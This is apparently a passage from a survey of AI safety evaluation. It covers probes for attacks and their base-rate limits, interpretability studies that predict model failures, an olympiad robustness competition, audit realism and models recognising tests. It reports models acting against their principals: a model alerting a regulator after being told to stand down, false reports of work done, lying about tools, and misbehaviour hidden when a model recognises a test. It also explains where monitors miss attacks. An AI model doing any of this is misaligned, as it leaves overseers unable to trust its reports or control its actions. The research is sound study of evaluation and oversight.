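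The windowed probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, and the ordinary attention probe missed 10.0%. A benchmark with only short prompts would therefore have shown almost no difference between a probe that works on long inputs and one that misses seven out of eight attacks in them. The repair also did little for attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, since both probes missed more than 40% of those.

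Taking a maximum also gives harmless text more chances to be flagged. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with this in mind, treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

They also had the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their tests, this combination could make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Google drew on this work for the probes it now runs on Gemini in live use.

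### When almost every session is innocent

Suppose a probe catches 99% of true cases and gives false alarms on only 1% of the rest, and that one session in 10,000 is a true case. A million sessions would then include:

- 100 true cases, of which the probe catches 99
- 999,900 other sessions, of which it flags 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. If attacks were this rare, about 1.3% of the windowed Gemini probe's alarms would be correct, since it missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't reflect this problem because they don't depend on how common the true cases are.

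For half the alarms to be correct, the probe in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Adding a second check that also catches 99% of true cases and clears 99% of the false alarms would achieve much the same result, leaving 98 true cases and 100 false ones. However, this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. On harmless questions about security that resemble attacks, the windowed probe gave false alarms 6.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.1%. If both tend to flag the same questions, the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

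A tester would also need about 30,000 innocent sessions without a single alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues had 295 sessions without false claims, which is enough to rule out a very poor detector but not to approve one for this use.

Missed cases are harder still to count. Reviewers can read the sessions that a probe flags, but in the example the one missed case is somewhere among the nearly 990,000 sessions it didn't flag. A tester can get around this by measuring the false-alarm rate and the catch rate on different data. Ordinary traffic gives a realistic false-alarm rate because nearly all of it is innocent. To measure the catch rate, the tester can insert known cases into realistic sessions, much as Kramár and colleagues hid attacks among files of code. Because these cases are planted, the accuracy of the measured catch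 rate depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

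## Testing whether internals predict failures in frontier mathematical reasoning

Deception is hard to label because nobody knows for certain what the model believed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a tool to predict what a model will do on an input that nobody has run yet. They record the prediction, then run the input. Because they check the prediction against the model's own output, they need neither a known circuit nor a planted quirk, and they can test a model of any size.

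An interpretability tool's predictions are useful when running the model on every input isn't practical, for example because users will phrase a request in more ways than a developer can try. A correct prediction doesn't show that the tool found the mechanism, just as a mechanic can often predict from a car's age that it will fail its inspection without knowing what is wrong with it. Comparing the tool with a black-box baseline therefore still matters.

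### Predicting from a mechanism or from its traces

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used mechanisms that researchers had already located. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, the facts in RAVEL, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the method of solving the task. Such prompts are *out of distribution*, meaning they differ systematically from the ones the researchers used to develop the tool.

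Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this on the Mary-and-John task:

1. On ordinary prompts, find the directions in which the model stores whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, for example one with names from another language, and save the values along those directions.
3. Patch these values into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
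4. Count how often the patched model gives the answer that the known algorithm predicts.

If the values work in the ordinary prompts, the model probably computed the variable on the new prompt too, so its answer there is probably right. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, on test sets with equal numbers of each:

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
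|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price questions: new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John: names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL: different worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: added distractor | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction following: rephrased template | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The confidence scores come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The column shows the best of four versions in each row, though a user couldn't know in advance which version that would be. Even so, counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes.

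Counterfactual simulation had no such advantage over confidence on ordinary MMLU questions, where it scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU mixes subjects such as law and algebra, which share little except the multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. This problem would be worse in olympiad mathematics, where nobody has an algorithm to check the model against.

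Sets of directions that scored higher on interchange interventions, MIB's measure of success, were generally better at predicting correct answers. But some directions in early layers had nearly perfect intervention scores and were still poor predictors. The model probably computes the values they represent easily, even on prompts where it makes a mistake later.

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict behaviour on a new kind of input using only activations on familiar inputs. They trained 270 tiny transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, strings were properly nested exactly when they had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could get every answer right by counting or by checking the nesting. A model's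 answer on "())(" shows which rule it learned, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

The researchers looked for attention heads that track nesting errors in familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

When the researchers held out models at random, the presence of a head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, but a simple baseline that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and one other training setting scored 0.95. When they instead held out every model with a particular combination of settings, the baseline scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing, while the heads scored 0.73. Internals were therefore useful for models unlike any in the training set, which is the situation an auditor of a new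 frontier model faces.

Some of the heads that predicted a model would follow the nesting rule also made it follow the rule less closely. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns from models with one type of head, the models followed the rule more closely. In another experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

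This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role were the most reliable predictors, but the two studies made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model, where the answer depends on whether the model computed the variable for that input. Li and colleagues compared models, and any by-product of learning a rule can help identify the models that learned it. Such a by-product is enough to warn of failures, although fixing the behaviour requires finding its cause.

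Intervening on familiar inputs may not reveal that cause. Removing all the attention patterns lowered the parenthesis models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes a related problem with replacing a model with a simpler version that is easier to understand. The simpler version usually matched the original less well on new kinds of input, and sometimes generalised when the original did not.

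### Predicting behaviour that nobody selected

Both 2025 studies chose the behaviour in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead takes it from a model's ordinary responses. A language model reads 30 responses to each prompt and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, and the proposed cause was that two parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

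In the test, a predictor received the original conversation and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor in the main experiments was Claude Opus 4.8. Some predictors could also query one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

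None of the tools helped predictors do better than they did from reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families. Karvonen and colleagues chose each tool because it had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models, so the result is direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not transfer to natural ones.

The tools often gave accurate descriptions. For the coding error, one tool described Gemma as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, and this helped the predictor. But the output usually described a feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the conversation, without showing whether one caused the other.

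Karvonen and colleagues partly defend the tools. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a more complex one might have a clearer representation. Anthropic also uses such tools to look for signs that a model recognised a test or knew it was concealing something, which is different from predicting the effect of an edit. But a claim such as "the model thought it had permission" is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently without that belief. The researchers therefore treat causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

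### Puzzles as evidence about reasoning

Mathematics suits this kind of test because answers are easy to check and a problem's names and numbers can change without changing how it is solved. GSM-Symbolic, a paper by Apple researchers, turned school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models tended to do worse on the new versions. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested are now old, so the paper is useful mainly for its method.

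In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm barely helped. The team concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

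Within days, Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had to write out every move, so a long solution might not fit within the output limit. When he asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, several models succeeded. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the models failed the test if they didn't list moves.

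The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable fully explains the failures on those puzzles, but the output limit explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi results. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. Ten disks would need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a later replication, supports both conclusions. Models still failed at around eight disks when allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable puzzles.

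Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved, without an error, a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves. They gave a language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and used voting to catch mistakes. This shows that a system built around a model can execute a very long solution, but it doesn't test whether the model itself can find the strategy or keep track of the whole puzzle.

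The original experiment controlled the inputs and checked every move exactly, but a score of zero could still mean that the model reasoned badly, ran out of space, declined to write thousands of lines or faced an impossible task. A tool trained to predict such scores would learn a mixture of these causes.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Štefánik and colleagues apply the template method to olympiad problems in their proposed competition. Entrants receive a problem that a model has answered correctly and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the problem changes. Each test case is a triple (X, M, Δ), where X is the problem, M is the model and Δ is a set of changed versions. The label is

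- 0 if M gets a majority of the changed versions wrong
- 1 otherwise

The organisers call these labels non-robust and robust. They take 180 problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), the Japanese Mathematical Olympiad and the last two years of an American contest, and say that half have never appeared online. Entrants can train on 150 of them. The other 30 stay private, and the organisers run each submission on them without internet access. Pairing each problem with at least eight of the best models from the third AIMO contest gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. One track covers all models, and another covers only those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

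For each problem, the organisers write a *symbolic template*, which consists of the problem text with the inputs left blank, limits on the input values, and a short program that computes the answer. One template describes a triangle ABC with a circle through A, B and a point X on side AC. The solver has to find the length of a segment as a fraction m/n and report m + n. With BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, the program gives 751.

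These lengths make BC tangent to the circle, which allows a shortcut. With lengths of 12, 14 and 4, BC is no longer tangent and the right answer is 232, but a solver who still uses the shortcut gets 77. On the first triangle, this solver would look as good as one who checks whether the shortcut applies. A successful interpretability method would distinguish the two before anyone changed the lengths.

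The changes that the organisers have tried so far don't include simply replacing the numbers, though the list is open and the templates allow it. The table shows one published example of each type:

| Type of change | What changes | Model | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | The wording | GPT-5.2 | 100%, 60% |
| Rename | Names of variables or objects | Qwen3.5 | 60%, 20% |
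| Domain | The setting, with the same mathematics | Qwen3.5 | 60%, 10% |
| Distract | An irrelevant but plausible statement is added | Qwen3.5 | 60%, 20% |
| Typos | Harmless spelling or formatting errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60%, 30% |
| Expert perturbation | A specialist's misleading edit that preserves the answer | GPT-OSS-120B | 70%, 20% |
| Expert no-solution | The problem becomes unanswerable, for example because a premise is missing | Qwen3.5 | 100%, 10% |

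The organisers picked these cases to show that their changes can disrupt strong models, so the table can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The three middle rows for Qwen3.5 all come from one problem. Every accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with ten attempts per version. If so, a gap as large as the one between 60% and 30% would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

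Štefánik and colleagues have tested two baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using a sample of the data. A probe on the last token of the problem reached 58.4% accuracy (±7.5), which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69.2% (±10.1). Both figures may be somewhat optimistic because they are the best results among several kinds of classifier, and the probe's figure also comes from the best layer. They also plan a third baseline, which estimates how much the model's answer depends on memorised training data.

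The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 and hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December, so the competition has no final results yet.

### What a good score would mean

The competition comes much closer to frontier use than MIB or InterpBench, because the models are strong, the problems are difficult and nobody planted the weaknesses. But the meaning of a score depends on the labels, and the proposal defines robustness in two ways. In the text, a model is robust only if it is correct on all the changed versions of a problem, while in the formula it is non-robust only if it fails on a majority of them. A model that gets three of ten versions wrong is therefore non-robust by the text and robust by the formula. On the competition's website in May 2026, Štefánik and colleagues described another version of the task, with one robust and one spurious model for each problem.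 A model counts as spurious there if it relies on at least one misleading pattern.

The organisers also leave out ambiguous cases, such as those where the model doesn't reliably solve the original problem. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases where an auditor would most want help, so accuracy in the competition will probably overstate accuracy on an ordinary set of problems. Some published examples might not qualify, since a model that solves the original 60% of the time is not reliably correct. The organisers could report how many cases they dropped and how submissions performed on them.

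Unanswerable problems need a separate score. A model may have a sound approach to a solvable problem but invent an answer when a premise is missing, because training rewarded it for always giving one. This is a real failure, but of a different skill, and it produces the two largest drops among the published examples. If the labels combine it with the other changes, an interpretability method could score well by detecting a model's tendency not to say that a problem has no solution.

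Entrants might also score highly without using interpretability, because they are allowed to use token probabilities and other black-box statistics. The organisers acknowledge that they are only assuming a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough, and their own confidence baseline beats their probe. The published rules don't appear to prevent a submission from rephrasing the problem, running the model on the new versions and checking whether its answers agree. With an hour per problem on eight GPUs, it could do this many times. That would work well for a customer choosing a model, but to judge the value of internals, the organisers would need a black-box baseline with the same computing budget.

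A submission could also use model identity as a shortcut. All the types of model in the private test also appear in the public validation data, so it could learn which models are usually robust. It could also learn which kinds of problem are fragile for every model. These shortcuts correspond to the training settings that beat the attention heads in Li and colleagues' random test. The organisers plan to report accuracy for each model, which will help, but holding out entire models would better test whether a method can audit a new one.

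The private test is also smaller than its 240 cases suggest. If a submission has an expected accuracy p, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

where n is the number of cases, m is the number of models per problem and ρ is the correlation between a submission's results on different models with the same problem. If all 240 cases are independent and p is 50%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. But a problem with an unusual weakness could mislead a submission about several models at once. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error rises to 6.8 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. A submission that scored 60% could then be guessing.

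Testing more models would barely reduce the standard error. With 100 models on the same 30 problems and the same correlation, it would still be 6.5 points. With eight models, reducing it to 3 points would take about 156 private problems. The organisers intend to compute confidence intervals by resampling test cases and to compare submissions case by case. They should resample whole problems instead, so that results on the same problem stay together.

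### Studying one model to explain another

Entrants get full access to the competition's models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed. Outsiders can show that rewording a problem makes these models fail, but they can't patch an activation or train a probe to find out why. They might study an open model instead and hope that the explanation they find also applies to the closed one.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested part of this idea on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main task, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each question they computed the log-odds

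ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt to see how much ℓ changed. For example, if removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 50%, ℓ falls from 1.39 to 0, so the sentence contributed 1.39 towards "yes". Two models agree in their *predictions* if their log-odds rise and fall together across questions, and in their *attributions* if the same sentences matter to both. The researchers measured each kind of agreement by r², where 1 is perfect agreement up to a change of scale.

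Median agreement across pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on attributions to 0.17. Two models can therefore give the same answers while relying on different parts of the text, so similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that one can substitute for the other.

The picture changes if we look separately at questions with the same correct answer:

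| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Much of the agreement on predictions comes from both models separating "yes" questions from "no" questions. Among questions that both get right, they agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. A stand-in may therefore be more useful for explaining shared successes than the overall figures suggest, but these results don't show whether it helps explain failures.

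Similar internals were not a reliable guide either. Attention patterns in the open models agreed very closely (median 0.90) but had almost no power to predict which sentences mattered to another model (0.002). Comparing attention alone would have suggested that the models worked in much the same way.

Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, as a stand-in to identify the sentence in the passage that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. An auditor without access to the closed model could use the strength of support in the open model to decide when to trust its choice of sentence.

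None of this has yet been tested on olympiad mathematics. The researchers used only tasks with a few fixed answers, while a mathematical solution may run to thousands of words. They also had to exclude Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models' word probabilities aren't available. Removing a sentence shows whether that input matters but doesn't identify the circuit that uses it, so even high agreement between two models wouldn't establish that they share a mechanism.

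A study of robustness could use a simpler check that needs only final answers. Researchers could run the open and closed models on the same changed problems and see whether both fail on the same ones more often than problem difficulty would predict. Without that extra overlap, an explanation of the open model's failures is unlikely to apply to the closed model. If the overlap is there, the explanation may apply to both, and researchers can test it by using it to predict which new changes will make the closed model fail.

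## Making the test setting resemble deployment

Olympiad problems are hard enough to challenge frontier models, but a model can easily tell that they come from a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge from records of its own sessions whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99.9% of its attempts at an American mathematics contest as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

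Tests also differ from real use in who writes the input, how long the session lasts, what software surrounds the model and how success is scored. Each difference can change how the model behaves or how the benchmark's designers label that behaviour. The interpretability tool then has different behaviour to explain or a different answer key to match.

### Who writes the input, and for how long

Developers often look for misbehaviour in simulated sessions. In Petri, the auditing tool whose transcripts some AuditBench agents received, an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls, following a short *seed instruction* about what to test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Petri audits with more realistic versions of the same audits.

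One seed makes the target a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt states this openly and the user bluntly asks for MDMA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the realistic version, the system prompt looks like any online shop's, and the user writes like a customer who was scammed last month. Sonnet searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, but stopped itself one turn later. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused in both versions.

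Realism can also reduce misbehaviour. Another seed puts the target in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, the company was about to submit false figures, and GPT-5.5 alerted the regulator after a director had told it to stand down. In the realistic version, nobody told it to stand down and it could reach the plant manager. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the reporting decision to the managers.

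The realistic audits were also longer. The share that reached the limit of 30 turns rose from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also reported work it hadn't done more often. It told one director that it had sent a notice to two people, although it had no email tool. The number of its audits with a high score for this group of behaviours rose from 5 to 14, out of about 150. The ordinary audits of the same seeds were too short, and offered too few tools, for the behaviour to occur often, so a team looking for false reports to test a probe on would have found few.

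These comparisons don't isolate one cause. The realistic audits had more detail, less pressure and a slower build-up as well as more turns.

### Tools and surrounding software

A deployed coding agent runs inside a *harness*, software such as Claude Code that supplies the system prompt, defines the tools and runs the commands. A test usually imitates this software, and small differences from the real harness can matter.

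Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave after release. They had the model continue real conversations in a test environment and looked for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it has searched the web. The rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies in the test and 35.2 per 100,000 after release. Because the conversations were real, the gap seems to come mainly from differences between the test environment and the live one.

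### How success is scored

Coding benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests, but the maintainers who decide whether to accept changes to a project may require more. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 solutions by five models. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each solution. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

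After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged their solutions than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were only poorly written, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

In this comparison, the models had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models can't meet the maintainers' standard. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

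Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this error and found it in only 1 of 27 problems, a small sample.

Interpretability benchmarks often use the task score as the label for evaluating a tool. Suppose a probe is meant to detect when a coding agent internally represents its fix as inadequate. If the designers label every solution that passes the tests as adequate, the probe is marked wrong when it correctly flags an agent that edited a test and left the bug in place. Having maintainers check a sample of the labels would show how often this happens.

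### Whether the model recognises the test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which give very different figures. They can search a model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. They can also search for *metagaming*, a broader category that Williams and colleagues describe as reasoning about the oversight process. Or they can show the model a finished session and ask whether it was a test. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2:

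| Sessions | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations, replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, the mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

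Scheming means secretly working towards goals that the developer or user doesn't share, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

GPT-5.2 can recognise nearly every test when asked, often from obvious features such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. That doesn't show it was thinking about tests while it worked. Its written reasoning probably understates its awareness, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe the written statements as a lower bound on awareness and say that asking the model directly probably comes closer to an upper bound.

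The language model that judges the transcripts also affects the result. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate 65 transcripts for stated awareness. The person's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the average score of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two judges used in the main results. For GPT-5.4 the correlation was at most 0.25, so a study with a weaker judge could have reported quite different rates from the same transcripts.

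A probe might detect that a model recognizes a test even when the model doesn't say so, but training the probe would require reliable labels. If researchers train it on tests and real conversations, it may instead learn to detect other differences between them, such as requests for solution.py. Deception probes had the same problem.

### Suppressing signs of recognition

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Anthropic tried to remove this influence in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which raised measured misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. In its simplest form, steering of this kind changes an activation h to

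h′ = h − αv

where v is a direction associated with recognising a test and α sets the strength of the change.

We can conclude that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave about 8% of the time in these situations if it believed they were real only by assuming that the subtraction removes its belief that they are tests and changes nothing else. But v might also carry general caution or suspicion of the user, both of which the model needs in real use. Without them, it might help a fraudster whom it would normally refuse. A large α could also push the activations far outside their usual range, and the intervention itself would then cause the misbehaviour.

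Even if the steering created the misbehaviour, the original 0% is unreliable because the model had recognised the test, so the true rate is unknown. If the steering didn't create it, the 8% still applies only to the scenarios that Anthropic chose, which may be much rarer in ordinary use.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with further experiments:

- Subtract random directions of the same length. If misbehaviour rises as much, the disturbance is responsible and not the content of v.
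- Subtract v in sessions that the model already takes to be real. If v represents only the recognition of a test, this should change very little.
- Leave the activations alone and make the test more realistic. If misbehaviour rises by a similar amount, the steering result becomes more credible.

The last comparison has given mixed results on other models. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. They also cite Gram, a project that audits Gemini agents, in which realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. Greater realism also changed what the models were asked to do, so none of these shifts can be attributed to evaluation awareness alone.

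### Making a simulation harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues used two methods to make audits more realistic. The first, *critique refinement*, spends extra computation on every action by the auditor:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the output of a command.
2. A copy of the target model criticises the draft and suggests how to make the session look more like real use.
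3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

The main version runs two rounds of this on each of four drafts, then holds a knockout between the four winners.

The second method, *DISH*, runs the target model inside a real harness: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are therefore real, but the auditor still invents the results of the tool calls.

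To measure realism, the researchers show a copy of the target model one audit and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell audits from real transcripts. The table shows the main results. Critique refinement used 149 varied seeds, and DISH used 12 coding seeds with a rephrased version of each.

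| Target model | Ordinary audit, varied seeds | Critique refinement | Ordinary audit, coding seeds | DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Only the Sonnet and GPT-5.5 gains from DISH are statistically significant. On the coding seeds, combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target, reaching 9% for GPT-5.5. Critique refinement also reduced how often the models voiced suspicion, while DISH had little effect on this.

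The target model helps to improve the audits and then judges them, so the gains might be specific to how that model judges realism. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The combination of both methods still ranked first.

Critique refinement can make audits drift from their seeds, because the easiest way to make an audit look ordinary is to stop testing for anything unusual. GPT-5.5's audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well they followed their seeds. Its critiques mentioned the seed's goal only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a small experiment, the audits stayed closer to their seeds when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead. Realism still improved on seeds where the audits stayed on track.

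The researchers also spent a similar amount of computation on longer audits, letting the auditor take 235 turns and try several approaches, then selecting the attempt with the most concerning behaviour. That attempt was more concerning than the critique-refined audit but much less realistic. An auditor who wants to find as many problems as possible may prefer the longer search, while the realistic version is more useful to one who suspects that the model behaves well only when tested.

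### Fifty real coding sessions

Many of the coding seeds describe dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A model might recognise these as tests however good the simulation is. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore took 50 real Claude Code sessions from research fellows, gave the auditor the first user message from each, and had it recreate the rest. The target model then compared each re-creation with the original, once in each order. Because the task is the same in both versions, the comparison mostly measures the realism of the environment.

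Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points across four Claude models, and DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them. But for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate was still below 20% with the better of the two methods. Most of the gap to real sessions remained, even though the tasks were ordinary ones from real users.

Combining the methods did not consistently beat the better single method here, and the researchers don't know why. The methods may fix different faults on the dramatic seeds, where critique refinement makes a suspicious task look more ordinary and DISH improves the software around it. In a re-creation the task is already ordinary, so both methods may be limited by the fact that a language model invented the files and command output. Noise could also hide a modest gain, since with 100 judgments per model, a win rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of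 at least 8 points.

The measure is also *intransitive*, meaning that its pairwise comparisons can give inconsistent rankings. The researchers repeated the comparison on Opus 4.7 with different auditors and wordings. On average, the model judged ordinary audits more realistic than the real transcripts 15.8% of the time and DISH audits 13.6% of the time, which makes the ordinary audits look slightly more realistic. But when it compared the two kinds of audit directly, it judged DISH audits more realistic 59.2% of the time. If every transcript had a single amount of realism, these orderings should agree.

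The same pattern occurred in 13 of 250 comparisons of individual tasks. In each, the ordinary audit won against the real transcript in one order and lost in the other, DISH lost to the real transcript in both orders, and DISH beat the ordinary audit in both. The split result could mean that the judge was influenced by which transcript came first, or that realism has several aspects and the judge attends to different ones in different pairs. Either way, a designer should report what the audits were compared with, and shouldn't treat a higher win rate as proof that one test is more realistic than another in general.

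### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to start from conversations that have already happened. OpenAI described *production evaluations* of this kind in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues have since tested them on about 1.3 million conversations with four models. They call the method *deployment simulation*:

1. Pick a random user message from recent conversations with the current model, keep everything up to that point and delete the rest.
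2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare.

As the earlier table shows, GPT-5.2 showed about as little evaluation awareness in replayed conversations as in real ones. The next table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

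| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

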